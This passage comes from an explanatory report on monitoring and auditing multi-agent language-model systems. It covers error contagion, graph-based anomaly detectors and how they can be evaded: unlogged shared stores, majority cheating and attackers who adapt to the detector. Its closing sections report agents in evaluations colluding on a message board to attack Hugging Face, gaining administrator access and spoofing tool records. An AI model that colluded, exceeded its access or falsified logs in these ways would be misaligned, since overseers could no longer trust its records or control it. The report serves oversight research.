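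*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can coordinate without roles or a fixed network. Every agent runs the same trained policy. Each sees its own evidence and short notes from its neighbours, but not the size of the group or the rest of the network. In a test where 64 agents each held a private part of the data, the groups succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with about 15% for groups that exchanged information by simpler methods. Zou and colleagues labelled some events in the records as recruitment afterwards, but the agents have no recruiting mode for a monitor to detect. The agents were trained to coordinate, so the result doesn't show that ordinary agents would organise themselves equally well.

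Zou and colleagues also prove that if identical agents follow the same deterministic rule from symmetrical positions, no single agent can become the leader, because they all always do the same thing. For a leader to emerge, some difference in task, position, history or chance has to break the tie. An overseer who finds an unplanned hub may therefore want to find out what set that agent apart, which could be as simple as having started first.

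The main difficulty with delegation chains is establishing who originally asked for something. If the planner gives a task to the price worker, and the price worker gives half of it to a new agent, the new agent's transcript may mention only the price worker. To find out whether the department wanted the work done, an overseer has to follow the chain back one link at a time.

### Measuring a five-agent network

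Suppose the bus team gains an editor, which formats the report once the checker has approved it. Ignoring direction, the team then has four links. The planner is linked to the price worker, the charging worker and the checker, and the checker is linked to the editor. Three standard measures describe this network.

- Degree is the number of links an agent has. The planner's degree is 3, the checker's is 2, and the other three agents have 1 each. In a directed graph, analysts count incoming and outgoing links separately.
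- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other agents whose shortest route passes through an agent. (If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction.) The planner's four colleagues form six pairs, and it lies between five of them, all except the checker and the editor. The checker's betweenness is 3, because everything for the editor passes through it. The others have 0.
- A connected component is a set of agents that can all reach one another through some series of links and have no link to anyone outside it. The whole team is one component. Without the planner, it would split into three: the price worker, the charging worker, and the checker with the editor.

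Now the workers start sharing a notes file. Each worker's degree rises from 1 to 2. The planner's betweenness falls from 5 to 4, because the workers can now reach each other without going through it. The team is still one component, so a monitor that tracked only components would miss the change.

None of these measures shows what the agents are saying, and every change has ordinary explanations:

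| Change | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's degree rises | It is becoming a coordinator, or is spreading an error widely | It has started sending routine notices |
| An agent's betweenness rises | The group now depends on it to pass on information accurately | Another agent has finished, and its contacts have moved |
| The planner's betweenness falls | Agents are working around their supervisor | Two workers are settling a detail directly |
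| Two components merge | Agents that should be separate have found a link | Both groups have started using the same reference file |
| A component splits | Some agents have moved to a channel outside the logs | Part of the work is finished, or the logging has failed |

### How far an error travels

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim the way epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. In each round, each neighbour that has adopted the claim passes it on to an agent with probability β, so an agent with k such neighbours adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. In all-to-all groups, β was about 0.37, which means that one such neighbour would convince an agent in a given round about 37% of the time, and three would do so about 75% of the time. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ per round.

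Early on, the claim spreads faster than agents drop it if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix, which measures how strongly messages feed back through the network. For ten agents, ρ is 9 in an all-to-all network, 3 in a two-way star and 0 in a one-way chain. The values of δ that best fitted the experiments were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it. At such low values, any network containing a loop is above the threshold, and its shape mainly affects how quickly the claim spreads. A chain has no feedback, but the claim can still pass down it.

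In groups of agents built with six popular frameworks, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even in some groups that had a reviewer. In the two star-shaped frameworks, it reached everyone when it started at the hub. When it started with a worker, the hub filtered it well, and it reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust, so ordinary mistakes may spread less.

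A network that stops errors can also stop corrections. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with six agents running on GPT-3.5. They took 500 multiple-choice questions the group had answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and measured how often the group's final answer became wrong. They then gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions the group had got wrong. They repeated both tests on networks ranging from a chain to one in which each agent saw the answers of all those before it.

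The single wrong answer had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the densest network, but the right answer had 10.5% more effect in the densest network than in the chain. Shen and colleagues reduced the score of agents with many links, so the difference in the number of answers that changed was probably larger. Accuracy was highest in networks of moderate density. The model is very old, and a later one might be better at telling a correction from a mistake. But the trade-off between limiting mistakes and spreading corrections doesn't depend on the model being weak, because even a capable agent can't benefit from a message it doesn't receive.

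How agents are linked also affects how well a group recovers when messages go missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports tests in which researchers deliberately introduced communication faults into groups working on 100 tasks. Across 1,408 cases with faults, switching to a flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT ran the broadest comparison. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming, and gave each arrangement the same computing budget.

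| Arrangement | Links | Error amplification in transcripts | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Each agent to an aggregator | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | All-to-all | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | Orchestrator to each agent | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator, plus some links between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Based on average success rates, they failed 1.18 times as often, and the other three arrangements failed between 0.98 and 1.03 times as often. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. The transcript measure did not significantly predict success once they controlled for other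 features of the groups, such as efficiency.

The comparison also varies whether answers are checked, not just how the agents are linked. Independent agents have no contact, so errors cannot spread between them, and the aggregator joins their answers without checking them. The centralised orchestrator does check answers, so its lower figure may be due to checking rather than to the star-shaped network.

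The type of task made a much larger difference. Centralised groups scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, but 50.3% lower on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. An operator can't choose a topology for safety alone, because one that limits the spread of errors may be useless for the task. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) analyses mathematically when a given number of agents can form a network that is reliable enough and also keeps errors from multiplying.

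### Finding the links that carry influence

The most direct way to test whether a message had an effect is to change it and rerun the group. Shen and colleagues did this with an agent's whole output, and an operator can do the same with a single link. Suppose the price worker's figure changes in 2 of 20 reruns with every message in place, and in 12 of 20 when the operator removes the charging worker's note. The note's estimated effect is the difference, 10 in 20, because the figure sometimes changes even when nothing is removed.

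This method can miss links that matter. If the same claim reached the price worker by two routes, removing either one may change nothing, and both links will look harmless. Testing every possible link among 1,200 agents with twenty reruns each would also take almost 29 million reruns, so the operator has to choose which links to test.

*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores that other researchers developed to study false statements by single models. One estimates how much an agent's answer depends on the text it was given, and the other estimates how much it depends on knowledge stored in the model. Splitting the first score by source gives an estimate of how strongly a receiving agent relied on each sender. Both scores require access to the model's internals, which operators usually lack when they rent a model from another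 company.

In one test, eight agents answered a question and a critic read all the answers. Seven of the agents had instructions to act as experts in different fields. The critic relied more on the expert whose field matched the question. The difference was small but consistent, as one would hope if the score measures influence.

In another test, a system searched the web and read files to answer 52 questions, and got 11 right. When Chen and colleagues removed the high-scoring evidence, it got only eight right. Removing the low-scoring evidence changed nothing. However, only six pieces of evidence in the whole test were decisive, and Chen and colleagues call the result exploratory and their reading of the scores heuristic. A high score is a good reason to rerun the group without a message, but it doesn't prove that the message changed the outcome or indicate whether the message was true.

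### Correlated outputs without direct messages

It is risky for an overseer without access to the agents' internals to infer links from whose outputs change together, as an experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) shows. In groups of ten, agents running on GPT-4.1 each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

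Riedl measured whether two agents' current guesses together predicted both agents' next guesses better than either current guess did alone. Such measures often come out above zero by chance when the records are short, so Riedl compared the results with those from scrambled versions of the data. One version mixed up which agent had made which guess, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. If the real data score higher than the scrambled data, the agents' behaviour is connected in some way.

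The groups showed signs of coordination, but the evidence from individual groups was weak and became much stronger when the results were combined. In one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a result significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The instructions also had a clear effect. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error when Riedl gave the agents personas and told them to think about what others might do, but not when he gave them the basic instructions.

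The agents could still affect one another indirectly, because each guess changed the total and the total determined the feedback they all received next. In a communication graph, this feedback would be a shared store that held one of two messages. An overseer who instead drew a link between every pair of correlated agents would wrongly show them communicating in private. Riedl makes no claim about which agent influenced which, and the experiment used only one task.

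Agents can also change together without influencing one another. If a manufacturer raises its prices overnight, every agent that reads the catalogue will revise its estimate the next morning. Shifting the data in time would not reveal the lack of influence, because the agents did change together. The shared mistakes of agents that run on one model can mislead an overseer in the same way.

Agents may be communicating even if their outputs are uncorrelated. If one agent tells another "I'll cover the chargers, you cover the buses", their outputs may become less alike because they split the work as the message proposed.

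To tell a link from a common cause, an operator can run a comparison group with the same model, instructions and documents but no access to the suspected store. If the agents' outputs are just as closely correlated in that group, the store probably isn't responsible. If the correlation disappears, the operator can check the access logs to see whether each agent read the store before changing its answer. An agent that changed its answer before reading the store must have got the idea elsewhere, possibly through a channel missing from the inventory.

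## Finding faults from the pattern of communication

Rerunning a group without a message or a store is a good way to test a suspicion, but an operator first needs a reason to be suspicious. An operator with thousands of runs a day needs a program to pick out the few that deserve a closer look. Researchers have built several that work from records of what agents did and how they communicated.

### Detecting, locating and explaining

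Detecting a fault means recognizing that a run is abnormal. Locating it means identifying the agent, step or link responsible, and explaining it means finding out why it happened. A program can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others.

Suppose the bus report goes through eight drafts when it usually needs two. A simple count of messages will detect this. The most unusual agent is the checker, which rejected seven drafts, but it was right each time. The fault lies with the price worker, which kept leaving out the battery. An operator who cut off the most unusual agent would therefore remove the only one that had noticed the mistake. Even after identifying the price worker, the operator would still need to find out why it kept making the mistake. The checker's comments may never have reached it, which would require a software repair, or the planner may have told it to copy catalogue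 prices exactly, which would require changing one sentence in the planner's instructions.

Knowing the cause of an error doesn't make the error easy to detect. An operator may know that its model overlooks footnotes and still be unable to tell which of last month's reports contain the error, because the runs that produced them looked normal.

### How LumiMAS monitors a whole run

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, describe a system of that name that attempts all three tasks in turn:

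1. Logging: software records when each agent starts and finishes, and every call to a language model or a tool. It keeps figures such as the duration and the number of tokens, along with the text the model wrote.
2. Detection: an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, processes the log. Because it has trained only on normal runs, it rebuilds unusual ones badly. If the difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alert. One autoencoder handles the figures, another handles the text, and a third combines the compressed versions of both.
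3. Explanation: one agent reads the log of the suspicious run and assigns it to a known type of failure or marks it as harmless. A second agent traces events back to the first agent that introduced the problem.

The tests covered seven applications, including a trip planner and a team of estate agents. Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs of each and tested the detector on 200 logs, half of which contained a failure. They built two of the applications to produce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased answers. In the other five, they caused failures by attacking the agents. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o acting as a judge.

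| Failure | Failures caught | False alarms on normal runs | Accuracy | Accuracy of the GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page sends an agent round in circles | 94.2% | 6.0% | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| The user's request contains malicious instructions | 84.2% | 23.8% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Someone has put false information in a database | 60.8% | 65.4% | 47.7% | 79.7% |

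The detector does best when a failure changes how the agents work, since an agent stuck in a loop uses far more time and tokens than usual. A false entry in a database changes only what the agents write. On those runs, the autoencoder that used only text was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding the performance figures made detection worse. Operators therefore can't assume that combining every available signal will improve detection.

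The combined detector took 0.057 seconds on average to score a log, while the fastest method based on a language model took more than eight seconds. The detector is quick enough to score every run, although the 0.057 seconds excludes the time the agents take to produce the log and the time the explanation agents take to read it.

LumiMAS was weakest at detecting false database entries. Its agent that classifies failures removed about 60% of the false alarms on average, but it often mistook attacks for hallucinations. This confusion is serious because an operator who believes that an agent hallucinated will probably correct the answer and leave the attacker's instructions in place. The agent that looks for the root cause was better than the judges at tracing attacks to their source, but slightly worse on hallucinations and bias.

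### How many alerts are right?

A test set in which half the runs fail makes alerts look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a group sends 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alerts: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- share of alerts that are right: 90 / 1,089 = 8.3%

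If half the messages had been harmful, the same detector would have produced 45,000 true alerts and 500 false ones, so almost 99% of its alerts would have been right. It would have had far fewer harmless messages to flag by mistake, even though it would have been no better at telling them from harmful ones.

Checking the 1,089 alerts would take a person about 91 hours at five minutes each. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half the alerts to be correct. Catching the ten missed harmful messages would only raise the share of correct alerts from 8.3% to 9.1%.

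A second check is usually the easier remedy. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the 1,089 flagged messages, it would keep 81 true alerts and about ten false ones, so 89% of the remaining alerts would be right. This assumes the two detectors err independently, which is unlikely if they run on the same model. Anthropic likewise filters its agents' transcripts in stages before a person sees any.

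LumiMAS has much higher error rates than the detector in this example. Averaged over the seven kinds of failure, it caught 76.8% of failures and flagged 26.7% of normal runs. If 100 runs in 100,000 failed, it would raise about 77 true alerts and 26,700 false ones, so about one alert in 350 would be correct. Even if the classifying agent removed 60% of the false alerts without losing any true ones, fewer than 1% of the remaining alerts would be correct. Ordinary failures are often more common than one run in 1,000. If a tenth of all runs failed, 24% of the alerts would be correct before any filtering. LumiMAS is therefore more promising for improving an unreliable group than for finding a rare attack.

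### Scoring each agent on a graph

LumiMAS treats a run as a sequence of events and gives one verdict for the whole run. Graph-based detectors also use the links between agents, and most are meant to identify which agent is at fault. For example, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which is designed to find agents that an attacker has taken over.

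XG-Guard first turns each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. This vector is the agent's feature on the graph. Links can also have features, such as the length of a message or a vector of its text, but XG-Guard uses only whether a link exists.

A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with those of the agents it receives messages from. In a much simplified example with two numbers per vector, four ordinary agents have the vector (1, 0) and read only one another. A fifth has the vector (0, 1) and reads the other four. Averaging the vectors of the agents each one reads gives (1, 0) for all five, which would hide the odd one. XG-Guard avoids this by adding each agent's own vector to the average, so the ordinary agents end up at (2, 0) and the odd one at (1, 1). A real network uses much longer vectors and learns how much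 weight to give each number.

The next step is to average all the agents' results, which gives the theme of the conversation, here (1.8, 0.2). An agent's score is its distance from the theme, which is 0.28 for each ordinary agent and 1.13 for the odd one. The theme is calculated separately for each conversation, so a group discussing chemistry isn't suspicious just because the previous group discussed buses.

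XG-Guard repeats the process for individual tokens, because a harmful instruction may take up only a few words of an otherwise ordinary reply. It then combines the two scores:

final score = reply score + c × token score

Both scores are on a common scale, and c is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rank agents in the same order and negative if in opposite orders. A negative c reverses the token score so that it no longer contradicts the reply score. When Pan and colleagues replaced the formula with a plain average, XG-Guard's ability to rank agents in one test of attacks through tools fell from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

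Training requires only normal conversations. The network learns to place agents close to the theme of their own conversation and far from the theme of a randomly chosen conversation, which is used in place of an attacker's unusual behaviour.

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on six combinations of attack and task across four network shapes, mostly with agents running on GPT-4o mini. They measured how often a randomly chosen malicious agent scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The results ranged from 87.1% to 99.6%, compared with 56.0% to 94.2% for BlindGuard, the best earlier method that needs no labelled attacks. They write that XG-Guard exceeded 90% in every setting, but two of the 24 results in their table are slightly below that.

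XG-Guard scores the agents, then cuts all of the suspects' links. In a star-shaped group answering common-sense questions, it reduced the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 47.0% with no defence to 20.7%. On school mathematics in the same kind of group, the share fell only from 15.0% to 11.7%.

These results are for locating attackers in groups already known to contain some. In the tests, XG-Guard always treated the three highest-scoring agents as attackers. The same rule would cut off three normal agents every time it was applied to a healthy group. To detect whether a group contains attackers, an operator would need a score threshold and an estimate of how often normal agents exceed it, which the ranking results don't provide.

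XG-Guard can also highlight the words that contributed most to a score, such as "find the personal details". This shows a reviewer where to start looking, although the highlighted tokens sometimes include punctuation marks. The highlighting explains why the program flagged the agent, but not why the agent wrote those words. The agent may have copied them from a file that someone else had tampered with.

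### Adding time and links

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) includes the order of events in the graph. Each agent appears once per round, with links from the agents whose earlier answers it read. Like LumiMAS, GUARDIAN rebuilds its input and checks for large errors, but it rebuilds both the agents' text and the links between agents. An agent can therefore get a high error score for an unexpected pattern of links even if its text looks normal. GUARDIAN removes the highest-scoring agent after a round and lets the others continue. It trains on the earlier rounds of the same conversation, so it doesn't need a collection of normal runs.

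The tests used groups of three to seven agents. In a typical test, one of four agents was instructed to argue for a wrong answer. In this setup, with GPT-4o on competition mathematics, ordinary debate reached the right answer 45.2% of the time and debate with GUARDIAN 72.1%. An existing method that selects which agents take part, without looking for attackers, reached 70.3%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on detecting anomalies.

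Depending on the task and the type of fault, between 67% and 95% of the agents GUARDIAN removed were actually faulty, in a measure that gives more weight to removals in early rounds. Mistakes matter in a group of four, where removing a sound agent takes away a quarter of the group. The history of the conversation was less useful in larger groups. On the same mathematics problems with the older GPT-3.5, the full version scored 56.2% with four agents, compared with 49.3% for a version that used only the current round. With seven agents, the full version scored 45.5% and the other 53.2%.

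A monitor could also score whole paths through the graph. *SentinelAgent* (2025) proposes looking for anomalies in agents, links and paths, partly to find collusion. In principle, this could catch a sequence of steps that are each acceptable alone, such as the three answers that identified the complainant in Leeds.

### Which agent made the decisive mistake?

When a group has clearly failed, an operator can skip detection and start locating the fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause.

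The definition works well for a simple blunder but less well when several agents share the responsibility. The bus report left out the depot's building work, and any one of three corrections would have fixed it. The planner could have assigned that topic to someone, the first worker could have included it, or the second could have. Under the definition, the fault is the planner's because the planner acted first. That is useful for someone rewriting the planner's instructions, but it leaves out that neither worker noticed the gap.

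Zhang and colleagues collected failures from 127 groups of agents and asked three experts to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 cases. The experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per case, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

Language models did much worse at matching the experts' answers. Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best result for the exact step was 14.2%, and below 9% in the most carefully designed of the groups. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may be considerably better. But identifying the agent is still much easier than identifying the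 step, since a log contains far more steps than agents.

Some later methods rely less on a model's opinion. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, mention AgenTracer. Its developers trained a fairly small model on failures they had labelled by replaying runs with changed steps and by planting faults. Replaying a run tests the definition directly, because it shows whether correcting the step would have led to success. It also requires at least one new run per suspected step, and more if the outcome varies between attempts.

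### What knowing the topology adds to a diagnosis

Finding the step that failed does not show what kind of failure it was. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used list of failure types. According to Liu and colleagues, the list is based on experts' analysis of records of runs. It contains 14 types in three groups: agents depart from their task or role, agents fail to coordinate, or nobody checks the result properly. Knowing the type narrows down the cause but does not fully identify it. For example, an agent may have "ignored another agent's input", one of the 14 types, because a message was lost or because it was instructed to prefer its own data.

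Liu and colleagues asked whether the shape of the network helps to tell these failures apart. In one of their examples, a group is building a program to transfer files. The reviewer asks for a test of incomplete transfers, but the tester adds tests for a function that squares numbers, and they pass the next review. The last exchange looks fine on its own, and the failure is obvious only to someone who knows that the group uses a shared message pool, which gave the tester access to the reviewer's request.

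In 851 records, the types of failure differed strongly between network shapes. Layered groups tended to lose or ignore information as it passed down the layers, centralised groups had more trouble with checking, and groups with a shared pool more often misread what earlier contributors meant. But these records came from three software frameworks, each with its own network shape, so the frameworks' instructions may account for some of the differences.

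Liu and colleagues then had two models diagnose the failures with and without information about the topology. The information was the name of the network shape, a description of how such groups typically fail, and the frequency of each type of failure in 400 earlier records. The scores, which have a maximum of 1, combine how many failures the model found with how many of its diagnoses were right, averaged over the 14 types.

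| Model | Failures | Without topology | With topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini | Natural | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4 | Natural | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| gpt-mini | Planted | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| gpt-5.4 | Planted | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The smaller model's score on natural failures doubled, nearly matching the larger model's score without the information. This gain probably overstates the value of knowing the topology. In the natural records, the name of the network shape also identifies the framework, so the model can use the frequencies to see which mistakes that framework usually makes. On the planted failures, which came from other frameworks and included another network shape, the smaller model gained only 0.017. The larger model gained 0.036 there, slightly more than on the natural failures, so the information seems to help a little beyond identifying the framework. Even the best score, 0.399,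 is too low for an operator to act on a diagnosis without checking it.

The practical case for the method is stronger. An operator who doesn't know the topology can have a model recover it from the record, which worked for 93.8% of the natural runs. The smaller model scored 0.346 with a recovered topology, almost as high as with the true one. A group usually keeps the same design for many runs, so the operator needs to recover the topology only once. Diagnosing 1,000 runs this way would cost about 6% as much as using the larger model for all of them.

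### When a link is missing

All these methods depend on a reasonably complete record, and an improvised channel makes the record incomplete. If two agents exchange notes through a store missing from the graph, a graph-based detector will combine the wrong neighbours. It may still flag a strange reply from an agent's own text, but it is likely to trace the error to the wrong agent, because the first one to repeat a false claim in the visible record will look like its source. In the bus team, the price worker would look like the source, although the guess came from the charging worker through the notes file.

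The usual remedy, which XG-Guard uses, is to isolate a suspect by deleting its links from the graph. This fails too, because the suspect could still write to the store and the others could still read what it had already left there. Shared pools are also the hardest topology to recover. When Liu and colleagues ran all the network shapes in one framework, so that the framework's style could not reveal the shape, they recovered 76.5% of the shapes overall but only 56.9% of the shared pools.

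LumiMAS depends less on the graph because it logs every tool call. An agent that starts writing long notes to a file will use more tokens and take more time, which may trigger an alert even if nobody knows who reads the notes.

### When the whole group changes

A detector also needs a standard of normal behaviour, and the standard may move with the group. XG-Guard's theme is the average of the current conversation, so it works only while most agents behave well. Suppose ten agents each have a single number as their feature, 0 for honest agents and 1 for those that have begun to cheat:

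| Agents that cheat | Theme | Score of an honest agent | Score of a cheating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | – | 0 |

If eight of the ten agents cheated, the program would isolate the two honest ones, and if all ten cheated, it would find nothing unusual. This is a realistic worry, since most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. GUARDIAN has a similar weakness because it learns what is normal from earlier rounds of the same conversation, which may already contain the problem.

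LumiMAS compares new runs with a fixed collection of old ones, so it could detect a change across a whole group if the old runs were sound. A detector trained on OpenAI's evaluations from June 2026 would have learned from runs in which agents were already using the message board, so it might have treated that as normal. Solomon and colleagues recommend regular retraining to keep up with changes to an application, but this carries the same risk if nobody checks the new training data.

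Keeping a reference for too long causes false alarms. Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool required retraining, but small changes to the task usually didn't. Detectors that learn from labelled failures can depend even more on the groups they were trained on. One classifier that Liu and colleagues tested scored 0.490 on frameworks in its training data and 0.226 on a new one. An operator can keep both a recent reference and an older, carefully checked one, and investigate when a group looks normal compared with the recent reference but not the older one.

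### Faults that researchers plant

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from faults that researchers planted. The researchers therefore know exactly which agent is responsible, whereas even experts are often unsure which agent caused a natural failure. Researchers can also create examples of attacks this way instead of waiting for real ones.

The disadvantage of planting faults is that they tend to be easy to find. In the tests of XG-Guard and GUARDIAN, a few agents had instructions to mislead an otherwise well-behaved group, and did so from the start. Some used phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate", which few honest agents would write. Liu and colleagues kept a planted fault only if it had clearly damaged the run, which removed the subtlest cases. Solomon and colleagues set LumiMAS's threshold using 100 examples of the failure they were about to test, but an operator facing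 a new kind of failure has no examples of it.

The tests also did not include attackers who adapted to XG-Guard. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep each reply close to the theme of the conversation and spread a harmful request over several agents.

An operator can get a more realistic estimate by planting faults that the detector has not trained on, including some that start small and grow over many rounds, some that affect most of the group, and some that spread through a data store missing from the graph. The false-alarm rate should be measured over a long stretch of ordinary work, because a detector that wrongly flags one normal run in a thousand will usually flag none in a sample of 100.

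## What it takes to audit messages between agents

Once a detector has flagged an agent or a link, someone has to find out what the agents told one another and what effect it had. This kind of audit depends on six conditions, and the bus team shows how each can fail while the other five hold:

1. The operator's system captured the message. The charging worker writes in the notes file that its electricity figure is a guess, then saves a new version without those words. The file store keeps only the latest version, so the auditor never sees the admission.
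2. The record is authentic, meaning that it shows what the agent sent. The price worker sent "480,000 euros". After the mistake came to light, someone changed the log to read "480,000 euros without battery".
3. The auditor knows who sent it. Both workers use the same account, so "I checked the charger prices" could have come from either.
4. The wording is legible. The price arrives in a damaged file that the auditor can't open.
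5. The auditor can recover the meaning from context. "Same as last time, minus the second item" is plain English, but the auditor doesn't know what happened last time.
6. Someone reads it in time to act. The checker warns at ten o'clock that the price is wrong, the department publishes the report at noon, and a reviewer reads the warning the next morning.

If each of the six conditions held independently for 95% of messages, only about 74% of messages would meet them all. Even messages that meet all six can be false, since an authentic record shows only that an agent made a claim.

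### How much of the traffic the records covered

The records of the Hugging Face attack allow a test of these conditions on a real group. The part of OpenAI's package server that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and directories. Agents began the name of each message with the same two letters, which narrowed the search to 1.2 million entries. The board limited the length of an entry, so agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, which made up 87% of these entries. An alarm based on the raw number of entries would therefore have mostly measured file sharing. Wijk and colleagues reassembled the pieces into about 6,000 files and counted another 63,000 separate messages. Together with some entries they could not classify, these make up the total of more than 70,000.

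The transcripts were harder to collect. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To measure how much these covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Without this check, the investigators might have treated the transcripts as a record of the whole attack.

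OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and identified a likely author for six more. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the collection, a sample of 100 would include at most one such message only about 4% of the time, so it is reasonable to estimate that the collected agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. However, many transcripts have gaps because an agent's container (its isolated workspace) reset or the recording stopped early, so the transcripts hold only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

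This check starts from messages on the main board, so it can't find an agent that communicated only elsewhere. Another board on the same server was active about five hours before the main one, and some agents passed files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server. There is no comparable figure for communication outside the server, but transcript searches suggest that it was a small minority.

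The board's authenticity is less certain than its coverage. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, and Wijk and colleagues saw none succeed. But by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran the server, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. Agents could have changed older messages before the copy was made without the investigators knowing.

### Who wrote a message and what it meant

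Anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13 an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages. Each published a public key that others could use to check that a later message came from the holder of the matching private key. By the end of the day 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the board's traffic. A signature showed only that the sender was the agent that had first claimed the name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

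Wijk and colleagues could search the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote a message. This is better evidence than a signature because it identifies the author whatever name it used. An auditor needs both the transcripts and the messages on the board. One agent lost part of its memory in a reset and later found messages on the board that it had written but no longer remembered, and the transcript no longer showed the agent writing them.

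Most of the separate messages were legible, in that they consisted of English words and abbreviations. The files were a bigger problem, because the investigators could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 they identified (77%) and opened far fewer.

Recovering the meaning was harder still. Apart from some names, the first message on the board was "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent meant that the flaw it was supposed to exploit produced an output that nothing else in the program used, and that it wanted suggestions. Other agents often understood such messages immediately, perhaps because they were running on the same or similar models and working on similar tasks. "PHASEONE" was the name of the agent that organised much of the work, but until their third visit to OpenAI the human readers believed it was a stage in a large project.

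The investigation began more than two weeks after the attack ended, so all of this reading came too late to stop it. Even faster reading would not catch every decision. One agent proposed a risky step on the board, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. OpenAI's new target of notifying staff within 30 minutes would be far too slow for that decision, but quick enough for a campaign that lasts several days.

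### Did altered records reach OpenAI's monitors?

Wijk and colleagues found altered tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible. More careful alterations would have been harder to detect.

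OpenAI reports that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

Both statements could be true if the logs that graders and monitors receive come from a different source than the transcripts that the investigators read. But Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had used a model to check how agents obtained their answers, the model would have read the same kind of transcript that they had. That makes a different source less likely, at least for graders.

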